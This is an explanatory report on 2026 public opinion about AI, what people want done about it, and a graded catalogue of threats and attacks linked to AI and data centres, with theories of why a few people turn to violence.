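# Turning public concern about AI into policy rather than backlash and violence

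## What do people fear about AI, and what do they want done?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for computer systems that do work people once thought needed a human mind, such as holding a conversation, recognising a face or writing software. Since the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, public debate has centred on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and then answer questions or carry out tasks. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models. The models run in data centres, large buildings full of computers that need a lot of electricity and often water for cooling.

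In 2026 worry about AI became a political force. It led to laws, ballot measures and local refusals to allow construction, and, much less often, to threats and attacks. Five terms need defining. Backlash is broad public hostility to AI or its makers, most of it lawful. A grievance is a harm, real or perceived, that people blame on someone. A worker has a grievance if she believes her employer replaced her with a chatbot, but not if she puts her job loss down to a recession. A channel is a lawful way for a complaint to change a decision, such as a vote, a hearing, a lawsuit or a regulator. Salience is how highly people rank an issue among their concerns, whatever their opinion of it. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends human control of the future.

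### How worried people are

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. In the latest round, from 22 to 28 June 2026, 52% were more concerned, up from 37% in 2021, and 9% were more excited, down from 18%, according to Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). Nearly all of the rise in concern came between 2022 (38%) and 2023 (52%), and the share has barely changed since. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) reports from Pew's data that the concerned share rose more among adults under 30, from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026.

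Other pollsters have found a similar mood using different questions. NBC News surveyed 1,000 registered US voters between 27 February and 3 March 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 57% thought the costs of AI outweigh its benefits, while 34% thought the opposite. Only 26% viewed AI favourably, and of everything on NBC's list, which ranged from politicians to the immigration police, only Iran rated worse. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports an October poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership of the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, in which 64% of Americans said AI is developing "too fast".

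Public opinion in Britain is similar. For *UK Compass*, the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights had YouGov survey 2,911 UK adults in December 2025. Of those surveyed, 69% were concerned about the future of AI and 19% were excited, while 65% thought AI was developing too fast and 2% too slowly.

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) puts the share of US adults who had used a language model in the past week at 65% in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2025. Pew's measure of concern did not fall over roughly the same period. These figures so far give little support to some economists' hope that fear will fade as use spreads, which is based on the fact that people who use AI fear it less. Perhaps users are less afraid because the less fearful took up the tools first.

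### What they are afraid of

The Chapman University Survey of American Fears, which asks people every year how afraid they are of a long list of things, drew more attention than any other poll in the autumn. The fullest figures are in a Japanese news report, カラパイア's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026). Chapman questioned 1,221 US adults online in April 2026 and published the results in October. Fear of corrupt officials came first, as it does every year. Fear of AI harming the political process came third, at 51.9%, and fear of AI hurting the economy came seventh, at 49.7%.

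Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, concluded from the 2026 survey that Americans fear AI more than a loved one's serious illness. The difference is a tenth of a percentage point (51.9% against 51.8%), in a survey whose margin of error must be close to three points, and the other AI item, about the economy, ranked below both illness and death in the family. The claim that AI entered the top ten "for the first time" is also weaker than it sounds. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), the only item under artificial intelligence was AI replacing people in the workforce, already at 49.2%, so the two AI items in the 2026 headlines look like new questions. Because many other fears fell, a score of 51.9% ranked third in 2026 but would have ranked below biological warfare a year earlier. The survey does show that about half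 of American adults are afraid of what AI may do to institutions they depend on.

Behind the general unease lie several separate fears, and different people hold them.

Job loss is the most familiar fear. In Britain, 74% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and 10% expect it to create them. Fewer people fear for their own jobs. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports that 28% of 1,330 Americans were very or somewhat worried in February and March about losing work or hours to AI. But 30% of that sample did not have a job, so the share among those in work is about 40%. Democrats worried more than Republicans (37% against 21%). In the British research, people thought the loss of low-paid jobs was both likely and worrying, but did not yet see AI as a threat to the professions.

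A second group of fears concerns children, relationships and our sense of purpose. Rainie and Anderson found that 69% of respondents expect AI to weaken bonds between people, and that 64% think it will undermine our sense of purpose rather than free us to find more of it. (They describe the sample in one place as US adults and in another as adult users of language models, so the figures may not describe non-users.) In Britain, women are 14 points more concerned than men about children's safety, the widest gap between the sexes on any AI risk. Deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of real people, worry the British most, with 51% "extremely" concerned.

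AI's use of electricity and water ranks lower as a national fear. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) places environmental harm from AI just behind high medical bills, which ranked eighteenth on the Chapman list. Concern is much stronger locally. In the Annenberg survey, opponents of a new data centre nearby outnumbered supporters by more than two to one.

People also worry about who will gain from AI. In the British survey, 68% thought it would mainly benefit "the wealthiest households and corporations", and 10% the working or middle class. All five focus groups reached this view unprompted. Of all the fears, this is the closest to a grievance in the strict sense, because people have somebody to blame. Income seems to matter in America too. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 54% of voters in households earning $100,000 or more viewed AI favourably, while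 60% of women without a college degree viewed it unfavourably.

The last fear is loss of human control, up to and including extinction. How many people say they are worried depends heavily on the question. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026), a national poll released on 30 September, asked US adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) summarises a Politico poll, published two weeks earlier, that asked over 2,000 adults about the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports an early June poll in which the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction was likely.

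| Pollster and date | What respondents said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a "moderate" chance that AI could destroy humanity | about 67% | Landymore |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain |
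| Politico, September 2026 | "Almost certain" that AI could wipe us out | 17% | Landymore |

A large majority of Americans take the possibility seriously, and about a quarter expect it. The September polls followed an unusual month in which a researcher left Anthropic and publicly accused it of gambling with people's lives, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for American AI companies to slow down together. Even then, Quinnipiac found more people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%).

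This fear has started to divide along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023 liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned that AI might end humanity, at 42% and 45%. By 2026 the liberal figure had risen to 61%, while the conservative figure had not changed. Democrats are also more likely than Republicans to call AI risks in general very serious, by 53% to 29% in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Still, this is far from a party-line issue, since 60% of Trump voters in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate chance of catastrophe.

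### What they want done

Nearly all Americans want rules for AI. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 91% thought it important that the country establish guardrails, and 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In Britain, 85% want stronger laws and 10% would rely on voluntary industry guidelines. Answers about the pace of development depend more on the choices offered. Politico found 48% in favour of pausing development. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports a preference for slowing over stopping.

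Questions like these have a weakness: agreeing to safety costs the respondent nothing. The political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a method that forces a choice. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults, at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person read short, balanced accounts of the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, and then compared nine pairs of imaginary regulations, three for each field. Every proposal had three features, which the researchers set at random:

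- its purpose: strengthening people's safety against AI harms, or strengthening technological innovation in AI;
- its makers: government authorities or technology firms;
- its reach: national or international.

In a conjoint experiment, respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. Because the proposals' features were combined at random, if people chose proposals with a particular feature more often, the difference can be attributed to that feature.

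Proposals with a safety purpose were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than proposals with an innovation purpose. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. These gaps understate the preferences a little. In three out of seven pairs, for example, both proposals had the same purpose, so the choice revealed nothing about which purpose people preferred. Excluding such pairs, simple arithmetic suggests that people chose safety over innovation about 60% of the time, and government or international rules over their alternatives about 53% of the time. The preference for safety is clear, but well short of the 86% who back safety standards when a pollster asks about them alone. People want AI regulated and are fairly relaxed about how, rating even the less popular kinds of proposal above the midpoint of the scale.

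The pattern has exceptions. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and not statistically significant in China. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. The Chinese preferred national rules to international ones and Americans were indifferent, so support for international rules was weakest in the two leading AI powers. In the workplace, respondents across the seven countries did not favour government over firms.

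Those who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally leaned further towards safety. Left-right ideology, which Lundgren and Tallberg measured with questions about equality, ownership and the role of government, made no difference. Occupation did not affect support for regulation as such. The main limits are that the proposals were hypothetical and that the survey measured opinion only once, before most of the events of 2026.

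### Whom they trust to do it

The public has little trust in those who might deliver these rules. In the September Quinnipiac poll, only 24% of Americans had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust rose from 29% to 41%.

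Governments do no better. In Britain, 80% distrust the government's ability to control AI. In the United States, 36% of 1,800 registered voters trust the Trump administration a great deal or a fair amount to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, and 55% trust it not a lot or not at all, according to Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026). Tech Oversight is an advocacy group critical of large technology companies. Some of this distrust is surely about Donald Trump, but it extends beyond him. In *Record-High 89% in U.S. Say Government Corruption Widespread*, Vigers (2026) reports that a record 89% of Americans think government corruption is widespread. Neither party has a clear lead on AI. Voters preferred the Democrats on the issue by 51% to 46% in an April Fox News poll, within the margin of error, but a September New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small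 edge, as Rothschild (2026) reports in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*.

Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and support for regulating AI. The British focus groups suggest why people who distrust government may still want it to set rules. Participants thought the state was capable of acting but feared that its leaders were too close to the industry. *UK Compass* reports that voters who have left the governing Labour Party are more anxious about AI than those who stayed. Among those who left, people who think the system can still correct itself tend to go to the Greens. The others tend to go to the right-wing party Reform UK, so they too are still acting through elections.

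### Why concern is not yet pressure

Worry on this scale does not by itself get a legislature to act, because most worried people care more about something else. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. Jain counts 25% of voters who think extinction is likely but leave AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% of all voters who both expect extinction and treat AI as a priority. Most of the people who ranked AI highly in June therefore had some other reason, though this estimate is rough because rounding matters with shares this small.

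The gap may exist because opinions about AI are shallow, and people tell a pollster that humanity may end as casually as they might agree that the weather is getting worse. Or the question may miss concern about AI that people express as concern about something else. The British researchers point out that voters meet AI through hiring tools, pricing and credit scores, and someone who names jobs or the cost of living as her top issue may partly mean AI. Each explanation is probably true of some people.

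It is unclear how far AI rose among voters' priorities between June and the November midterm elections, because The Argument's figure is a single reading from before the September warnings. Chapman's ranking can't fill that gap because it measures fear, and people can be very afraid of something that never decides their vote. General opinion of AI hardly changed during the year. In Quinnipiac's polling, 53% of Americans in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from March. If opinion held steady while AI became an election issue, the issue probably became more important to voters through particular disputes. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) names opposition to data centres as one of the most bipartisan issues of the midterms.

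They also see a danger in how loosely people use the word "AI", which can mean a chatbot, a surveillance camera, a data centre or a film robot. A protest against all of these at once doesn't identify a particular decision for an official to change, whereas a complaint about a planning permit or a hiring tool has an obvious channel. They also claim that the panic mostly serves the companies by advertising how powerful their products are. Little data supports this, and only 26% of Americans in the Politico poll thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt.

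Public concern about AI can change rules through elections, lawsuits, hearings and local votes, or it can lead to threats, sabotage and attacks on people. Ordinary political action is far more common. Luccioni and LaCroix's catalogue of the backlash consists mostly of street protests from India to France, students booing mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies, and cities, states and one country suspending data centre construction. It also includes two cases of property damage.

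## How much violence has there been over AI?

There has been little violence over AI so far, though more than the two cases of property damage in Luccioni and LaCroix's catalogue. Between December 2025 and September 2026, journalists and prosecutors described eight incidents in enough detail to judge them one by one. All eight happened in the United States or Canada, and nobody died. They range from threats against small-town officials to an alleged attempt to kill OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

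The evidence that AI was the motive is much stronger in some cases than in others, so each case gets a grade. The motive is "clear" if the suspect's words, a message left at the scene or a threat points to AI or data centres. It is "partial" if AI or data centres were one complaint among several, and "unclear" if only the target or the timing suggests a connection. The grades are for evidence of motive, not for whether the person charged is guilty.

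### Winter: two local disputes

The first two cases come from Inside Towers' *Data Center Opposition Gets Ugly* (2026). In December 2025 Amy Drake, a county councilwoman in Indiana, said someone had "swatted" her family while she was at a meeting about a data centre. Swatting means making a false emergency call so that armed police rush to a person's home. It is unclear whether the caller was angry about the data centre or had some other quarrel with her and picked an evening when she was out.

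In January 2026 police in Troy, Illinois, arrested a resident accused of threatening to shoot city officials or contractors. The motive is clear because the alleged targets were involved in a data centre proposal that the city was considering.

### One week in April

Early on 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis city-county council, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson had voted for a data centre in his district. He was at home, but nobody was hurt. Moneywise reported that the FBI was investigating but had not arrested anyone.

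The note makes the motive about as clear as it can be in an unsolved case, but it mentions data centres, not AI. People object to data centres because of electricity bills, water use, noise and the effects on their neighbourhood, and someone could object for all of these reasons without having an opinion about chatbots or superintelligence. The same is true of the threats in Troy.

Four days later, early on 10 April, a man threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting an outside gate alight (Newsday, 2026). Prosecutors say the man was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. The U.S. Attorney's Office says he was carrying a document under his own name in which he argued against AI, called for the killing of AI executives and investors, and asked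 others to join him (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

If that account is right, the motive in this case is clear and concerns AI itself. Investigators told reporters he feared AI could destroy humanity, according to Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence*. None of the other seven cases has a documented link to fear of extinction.

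On 12 April a passenger in a vehicle appeared to fire a gun towards Altman's property. Axios calls this a second attack on him and raises the possibility of copycats. The motive is unclear, since the location is the only link to AI in Axios's account.

### The case against Daniel Moreno-Gama

Moreno-Gama faces federal and state charges. On 13 April, federal prosecutors charged him with attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. Federal law counts firebombs as firearms. In California state court, he is charged with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty to both on 5 May.

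The prosecution and defense disagree most about what he intended. Federal prosecutors allege that he travelled from Texas to kill Altman, and that he admitted in the document to trying. His public defender, Diamond Ward, says the authorities are exploiting a vulnerable young man's illness by "turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder". According to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, she said that he has a history of autism and mental illness, and that he worked at a pizzeria and attended a community college before the attack. A judge has ordered him to stay away from Altman, OpenAI and other AI executives if he is released.

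At a hearing on 8 July, Ward said that her client had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis qualifies him for diversion, under which a defendant gets supervised treatment instead of a trial. The defence is not currently asking for diversion, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which the prosecution must show that it has enough evidence for a trial.

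If the court accepts that he was psychotic, that affects how responsible he was. It does not change the grade, because someone can be seriously ill and still choose a target out of fear of AI.

It is also uncertain whether he acted alone. In June, San Francisco police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout, and who they thought might be a co-conspirator (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but an accomplice would make this a different kind of case, since two people who plan an attack together are closer to a movement than one young man in a crisis.

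### From May to September

In May Jennifer Zink, the treasurer of Saline Township in Michigan, resigned at a board meeting because of death threats. "I can't take it anymore. The threats," she said. The threats were clearly about a very large data centre, part of a building programme called Stargate by OpenAI and the software company Oracle. The board had voted against rezoning farmland for it, but construction went ahead after a settlement. *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026), a Newsweek report reprinted by the Miami Herald, gives as an example a wish that board members would die of Lyme disease, which is vicious but not a threat to do anything.

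The most serious alleged plan of the year has the weakest connection to AI. In June police arrested five people over a plot to attack a martial arts event at the White House, and prosecutors charged them with conspiracy to commit murder. The mother of a 19-year-old suspect had called the police and, according to prosecutors, told them that her son had joined an online group with grievances about government corruption, the handling of the Jeffrey Epstein files and data centres' use of water. The grievances in the case also included US support for Israel. The Herald opens its report with the plot, calling it "the latest sign" that anger over AI infrastructure is turning violent. That seems a stretch, because the target had nothing to do with AI and data centres were at most one of several motives.

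Late on 15 September, about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at the Montréal offices of Mila, an AI research institute (The Canadian Press, *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested*, 2026). Wilkins's *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti* (2026) reports that one slogan was "burn the data centers" and that another AI company's building nearby was also damaged. Police arrested a 25-year-old woman near the scene and later released her without conditions. The police statement Wilkins quotes mentions only broken windows and painted walls, though he writes that the vandals "ransacked" the offices.

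| Date | Incident | Motive | Concerned with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | False emergency call, Indiana councilwoman's home | Unclear | Perhaps a data centre | Inside Towers |
| January 2026 | Alleged threat to shoot officials or contractors, Troy, Illinois | Clear | Data centre | Inside Towers |
| 6 April | Shots into Ron Gibson's home | Clear | Data centre | Moneywise |
| 10 April | Firebomb at Sam Altman's home, threat at OpenAI | Clear | AI itself | U.S. Attorney's Office |
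| 12 April | Apparent gunfire near Altman's home | Unclear | Unknown | Axios |
| May | Threats against Saline Township board | Clear | Data centre | Miami Herald |
| June | Alleged plot against White House event | Partial | Data centres among other grievances | Miami Herald |
| 15 September | Vandalism at Mila and a second building | Clear | AI and data centres | Wilkins |

### What counts as violence over AI?

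The total for these ten months ranges from two to nine, depending on the definition. Only the Gibson and Altman cases were attacks on people's homes with a clear motive. Including property damage adds Mila, for a total of three. The apparent gunfire near Altman's home makes four, and the alleged White House plot makes five. Threats and a hoax call account for three more incidents, bringing the total to eight. Counting places instead of incidents gives nine, because OpenAI's offices and the second building in Montréal are listed separately, while Altman's home is listed only once.

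Each of these choices is defensible, but they suit different questions. Broken windows matter little when estimating how likely it is that a person will be killed. But a study of intimidation has to include threats, because Zink's resignation shows that a threat can drive an official from her post even if no one carries it out.

Whether a case counts as terrorism depends on the attacker's purpose. Craig Missakian, the US attorney in San Francisco, said his office would treat the Altman attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama acted to change public policy or to coerce officials. The same firebombing could therefore be counted in a terrorism database or in the ordinary crime figures.

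Threats are much harder to count than attacks because many reach only their target, who may delete them. Staff at Anthropic have also received threats, and companies have reasons to keep them quiet. *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* (Tom's Hardware) and *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) both describe threats against local officials as a national problem. The three cases of threats and hoaxes in the table are surely a small part of the total.

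Attacks on data centre sites are also easy to miss, because building sites of all kinds suffer theft and vandalism. Unless the culprit leaves a message or confesses, the police cannot tell a protest from an ordinary crime. So although none of the eight incidents took place at a data centre, that is weak evidence that nobody has attacked one.

People also wrongly attribute incidents to AI, such as a fire at a warehouse of the tissue maker Kimberly-Clark. A rushed list could easily include this fire, because a fire at a large company in a year of anger about automation fits what people expect.

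Arrest figures also overstate the violence. Police arrested at least 37 people in 2026 for protesting against data centres, according to a count that Tom's Hardware (2026) takes from the news site Futurism. Most had been peaceful and had broken minor rules. One was a farmer in Oklahoma who spoke for a few seconds longer than his allotted time at a town meeting. The eight incidents in the table led to at least eight arrests, five of them over the White House plot. Police have therefore arrested several times as many people at protests as over threats and violence, so the total number of arrests linked to AI is a poor measure of violence.

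### Do the data show a trend?

The number of attacks does not show a trend. There was one incident in the last quarter of 2025, then one, five and one in the first three quarters of 2026. Three of the five spring incidents fell within a single week. The numbers are so small that one more arrest or one discarded case would change the pattern. Press attention may also explain part of the spring cluster. After the attack on Altman's home, editors had a reason to run stories about threats in places like Saline Township, and to notice a mention of data centres in a list of grievances that they might otherwise have skipped.

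Axios wrote in April that there was "no clear trend" in AI-related violence. In June the Herald's report described the share of opponents turning to intimidation as "small and growing", but gave no figures to show the growth. In October Riley McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (2026), which compares the record of anti-AI violence with how earlier terrorist causes emerged. That is a sensible approach when there are so few cases to extrapolate from.

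The evidence that threatening rhetoric has increased is stronger than the evidence that attacks have. Clara Broekaert, an analyst at the Soufan Center, a research group that tracks political violence, says that since early 2024 there has been "a spike in online rhetoric and activism" threatening data centres and the people involved with them. Most of it encourages arson and sabotage against the buildings, she told Heatmap, but threats against developers' staff and politicians are becoming more common. She expects more sabotage, but not a large increase in violence against people. The vandalism in Montréal fits that forecast, though it is a single case.

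The order of events gives little support to another possible trend, a shift in grievances from executives to local officials. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage of the Royal Military College of Canada found this shift in an April study for the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy. But the false call to Drake's home and the alleged threat in Troy came months before the attack on Altman's home, and the shots at Gibson's house came four days before it. Even so, threats against officials may well be growing.

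Any increase in incidents also has to be compared with the number of disputes. According to the headline figure in Tom's Hardware, more than 500 towns have restricted data centre construction. Only four of the eight incidents arose from such local disputes. Even if the true number of these incidents were ten times higher, most disputes would still have involved no serious threat or attack. If the number of disputes grows quickly, threats can become more frequent without the average dispute becoming more dangerous.

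Local officials also face more threats over issues unrelated to AI. Princeton SPIA (2026), the university's school of public and international affairs, reports that threats against US officials rose sharply in 2025, which it describes as a serious escalation in the risk of political violence. But the Bridging Divides Initiative's *Threats and Harassment Dataset* (2026), from the same school, shows that threats and harassment against local officials fell between February and March 2026. It recorded 15 new events in March, most with an unknown or unclassified motive. Data like these can't show what share of the threats is related to AI, or whether that share is rising. The figures also stop just before the April attacks.

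Surveys by the University of California, Davis found that support for political violence in the United States fell in 2026. This is compatible with the year's attacks, because the people accused over these eight incidents are far too few to affect a national survey. Millions of people could stop supporting violence while a handful of others became more dangerous. The surveys cover political violence in general, so they also might not detect growing sympathy for attacks on AI companies. But they are evidence against the idea that the attacks of 2026 were part of a broader rise in Americans' approval of violence.

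## Why do a few people go from anger about AI to violence?

More than half of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI, yet police made only about eight arrests over the threats and attacks of the past year. Worry alone therefore can't explain the violence. Some researchers study which complaints about AI might make violence seem justified. Others study how the few people who act differ from the many who don't. Both groups know far more about approval of violence than about violence itself, because thousands of people will answer a survey but very few commit attacks.

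### Three kinds of grievance

Anti-technology extremism means supporting or using violence against a technology, its makers or its infrastructure. In *Stop the Machines*, Lubrano (2025) traces it through two centuries of hostility to machines and finds three recurring grievances. Material grievances are about livelihood. The Luddites, English textile workers of the 1810s, broke the machines that undercut their trade. Ontological grievances are about identity and belonging, and arise when technology seems to weaken people's ties to each other and to nature. Existential grievances come from the belief that technology endangers humanity.

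Most people with any of these grievances are peaceful. Lubrano finds the exceptions mainly among people with existential grievances who have given up on regulating technology and want to destroy it. Their model is Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, who killed three people and injured 23 in bombings that began in 1978. In his 1995 manifesto, he argued that technology forms a single self-sustaining system that nobody controls, and that humans are biologically unfit to live in it. If he were right, reform would be pointless, because fixing one part would leave the system running.

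Several movements that otherwise have little in common took up this argument. Insurrectionary anarchists think a technological elite is building a "prison-society". Eco-extremists side with wild nature against civilised humanity. Eco-fascists believe technology cuts a supposedly pure race off from its land. According to *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism*, an article in the American security trade publication HSToday, Kaczynski gained real influence among anarchists only in the early 2010s. Jacobin's *The Anti-Tech Backlash Is Going to Grow Stronger* (2025) describes a 2011 mail bomb that injured two scientists at the Monterrey Institute for Technology and Higher Education in Mexico. An eco-extremist group was targeting Mexican nanotechnology researchers at the time. Kaczynski repudiated the group in 2012 and later rejected the eco-fascists too, but both went on using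 his ideas.

Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, places the attack on Sam Altman's home in this tradition, as part of a quiet escalation over about fifteen years. He also says nobody has yet built a comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks, and existing databases often classify even Kaczynski under environmentalism. The escalation is therefore a specialist's judgement that nobody can check against a count.

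The tradition fits some recent European cases better than the North American ones. In January 2026 a German group called Vulkangruppe, which had earlier attacked a Tesla factory, cut power to more than 45,000 homes in Berlin. By contrast, the shots at Ron Gibson's home and the threats in Troy and Saline Township arose from disputes over particular buildings. No public evidence so far connects those incidents to any of the three movements.

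### Who gets the blame

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, whose April study for the Combating Terrorism Center came up earlier, builds on Lubrano's categories but expects anger about AI to spread well beyond those movements. He groups the grievances into three domains:

- **The economic order:** who loses work, who gets rich, and who has to live beside the data centre.
- **State and institutional power:** governments that fail to control AI, or that use it for surveillance and war.
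- **The social and personal fabric:** the loss of community and identity, and direct injury, as when a family blames a chatbot for a suicide.

AI can create a grievance, make an old one worse, or give scattered complaints a common object.

Veilleux-Lepage thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because of the accountability gap, in which an AI-mediated decision harms someone and no identifiable person answers for it. Suppose a computer system refuses someone's claim for benefits. The official who sends the letter didn't make the decision, the programmers designed the system months earlier without knowing the claimant existed, and the manager who bought it never saw the case. The claimant can't find anyone to hold responsible. He argues that the blame then moves to whatever is visible, such as a chief executive, a local politician or a building.

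The last step is doubtful. He notes that discontent turns into action more readily when people have a named target. AI hides the people responsible, so its victims could just as well become resigned. He thinks they will find substitute targets instead, and relies on historical analogies to support this.

The clear cases of 2026 don't show attackers choosing a stand-in for the person they blamed. Gibson had backed the data centre in his district, and Altman runs OpenAI. No report connects any of the eight incidents with a person who suffered from an automated decision and then attacked somebody else. The accountability gap may be a serious injustice and still have played little part in the violence so far.

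Veilleux-Lepage also describes a "tempo problem". Regulators, courts, schools and labour protections can absorb much of the harm from a new technology, but they take years or decades to adapt, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within months. In the meantime, people who are hurt may have nowhere to take their complaints. He argues that speed matters because it persuades people that the lawful routes are closed, though he does not claim that it causes violence directly.

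Half of the eight incidents arose from local disputes over data centres, in which councils and boards were already making decisions. If slow institutions were driving people to violence, we would expect incidents to be concentrated where institutions are slowest, such as around national policy on jobs. The people who made threats in those local disputes may have been angrier about the decision than about how long it took.

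### From opinion to action

Grievances are common, so a theory of violence also has to explain what happens to individuals. In 2005 the psychologist Fathali Moghaddam compared the process of becoming violent to climbing a staircase that narrows as it rises. Everyone who thinks society treats them unfairly is on the ground floor. Some climb to the first floor to look for a remedy, and most stop there if they find one or if they think those in charge make decisions fairly. Others go on to the second floor, where they direct their anger at an enemy. On the third floor they come to see violence as morally right, and on the fourth they join a group that divides the world into "us" and "them". The few who reach the fifth floor overcome their inhibitions and attack.

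The grievances Veilleux-Lepage describes fit the ground floor of Moghaddam's staircase, and closed channels fit the first. The upper floors fit the AI cases less well, because Moghaddam had in mind organisations that recruit and train their members, and prosecutors have described no such organisation behind the attack on Altman's home.

Two other psychologists, Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, doubt that everyone goes through the same stages. They distinguish radicalisation of opinion, which is coming to think violence is justified, from radicalisation of action, which is coming to commit it. They picture each as a pyramid. The opinion pyramid runs from people who don't care about the cause, through sympathisers and people who justify violence, to a few who feel a personal duty to use it. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing, through lawful activists and lawbreakers, to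 terrorists. Someone can be high in one pyramid and low in the other. For example, a person may defend violence all his life without committing any, or may join an attack out of loyalty to a friend and adopt the ideology afterwards.

Many more Americans say political violence can be justified than say they would commit it. Pear's *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* analysed the answers of 8,620 American adults from May and June 2022. About a quarter of Democrats, and between 35% and 50% of Republicans depending on the group, thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 17 political aims. Fewer than 3% of respondents said they were very or completely willing to threaten, injure or kill someone for a political purpose, with no significant difference between the parties. Three percent of American adults would be about eight million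 people, so most of those who say they are willing evidently never act.

The share of people who approve of violence also depends on the question asked. Maese and Ritter's *Youth, Loneliness and Political Violence in the U.S.* reports Gallup's finding that 16% of Americans said violence for a political goal is "sometimes OK". In Polarization Research Lab's *Americans reject political violence, but see it as an imminent threat* (2025), fewer than 1% endorsed acts such as murdering a political opponent. Some of the difference comes from people misunderstanding the question. In Ohio State University's *Do Americans really support political violence?*, an AI interviewer asked people what they meant by their answers, and many had taken "use of force" to mean legal action or the removal of a president.

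Misunderstanding can't explain everything, though. Emerson College polled voters in December 2024, about a week after a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. Of those aged 18 to 29, 41% called the killing completely or somewhat acceptable, and they knew exactly what the question was about. But approving of a killing someone else carried out is very different from planning one.

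Illness plays little part in either model, but it is the defence's explanation in the case against Daniel Moreno-Gama and might account for a decision to attack better than any belief about AI.

### What online material adds

*Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), by extremism researcher Jordyn Abrams for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), describes two kinds of online content that might lead to violence. Some content has a purely technological aim, such as destroying AI or the whole industrial system. Other content comes from existing extremist groups, which use complaints about technology to draw people towards a different cause, so somebody who begins by worrying about surveillance could end up among neo-Nazis.

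Abrams relies on selected examples, which can show that a route to violence exists but not how many people take it. One of Lubrano's examples suggests that very few do. In spring 2026 police in Rome detained a man on suspicion of planning terrorist acts inspired by Kaczynski. He allegedly ran an Instagram page that expressed extremist views and had more than 200,000 followers. If that is true, many people saw the material and nearly all of them did nothing violent.

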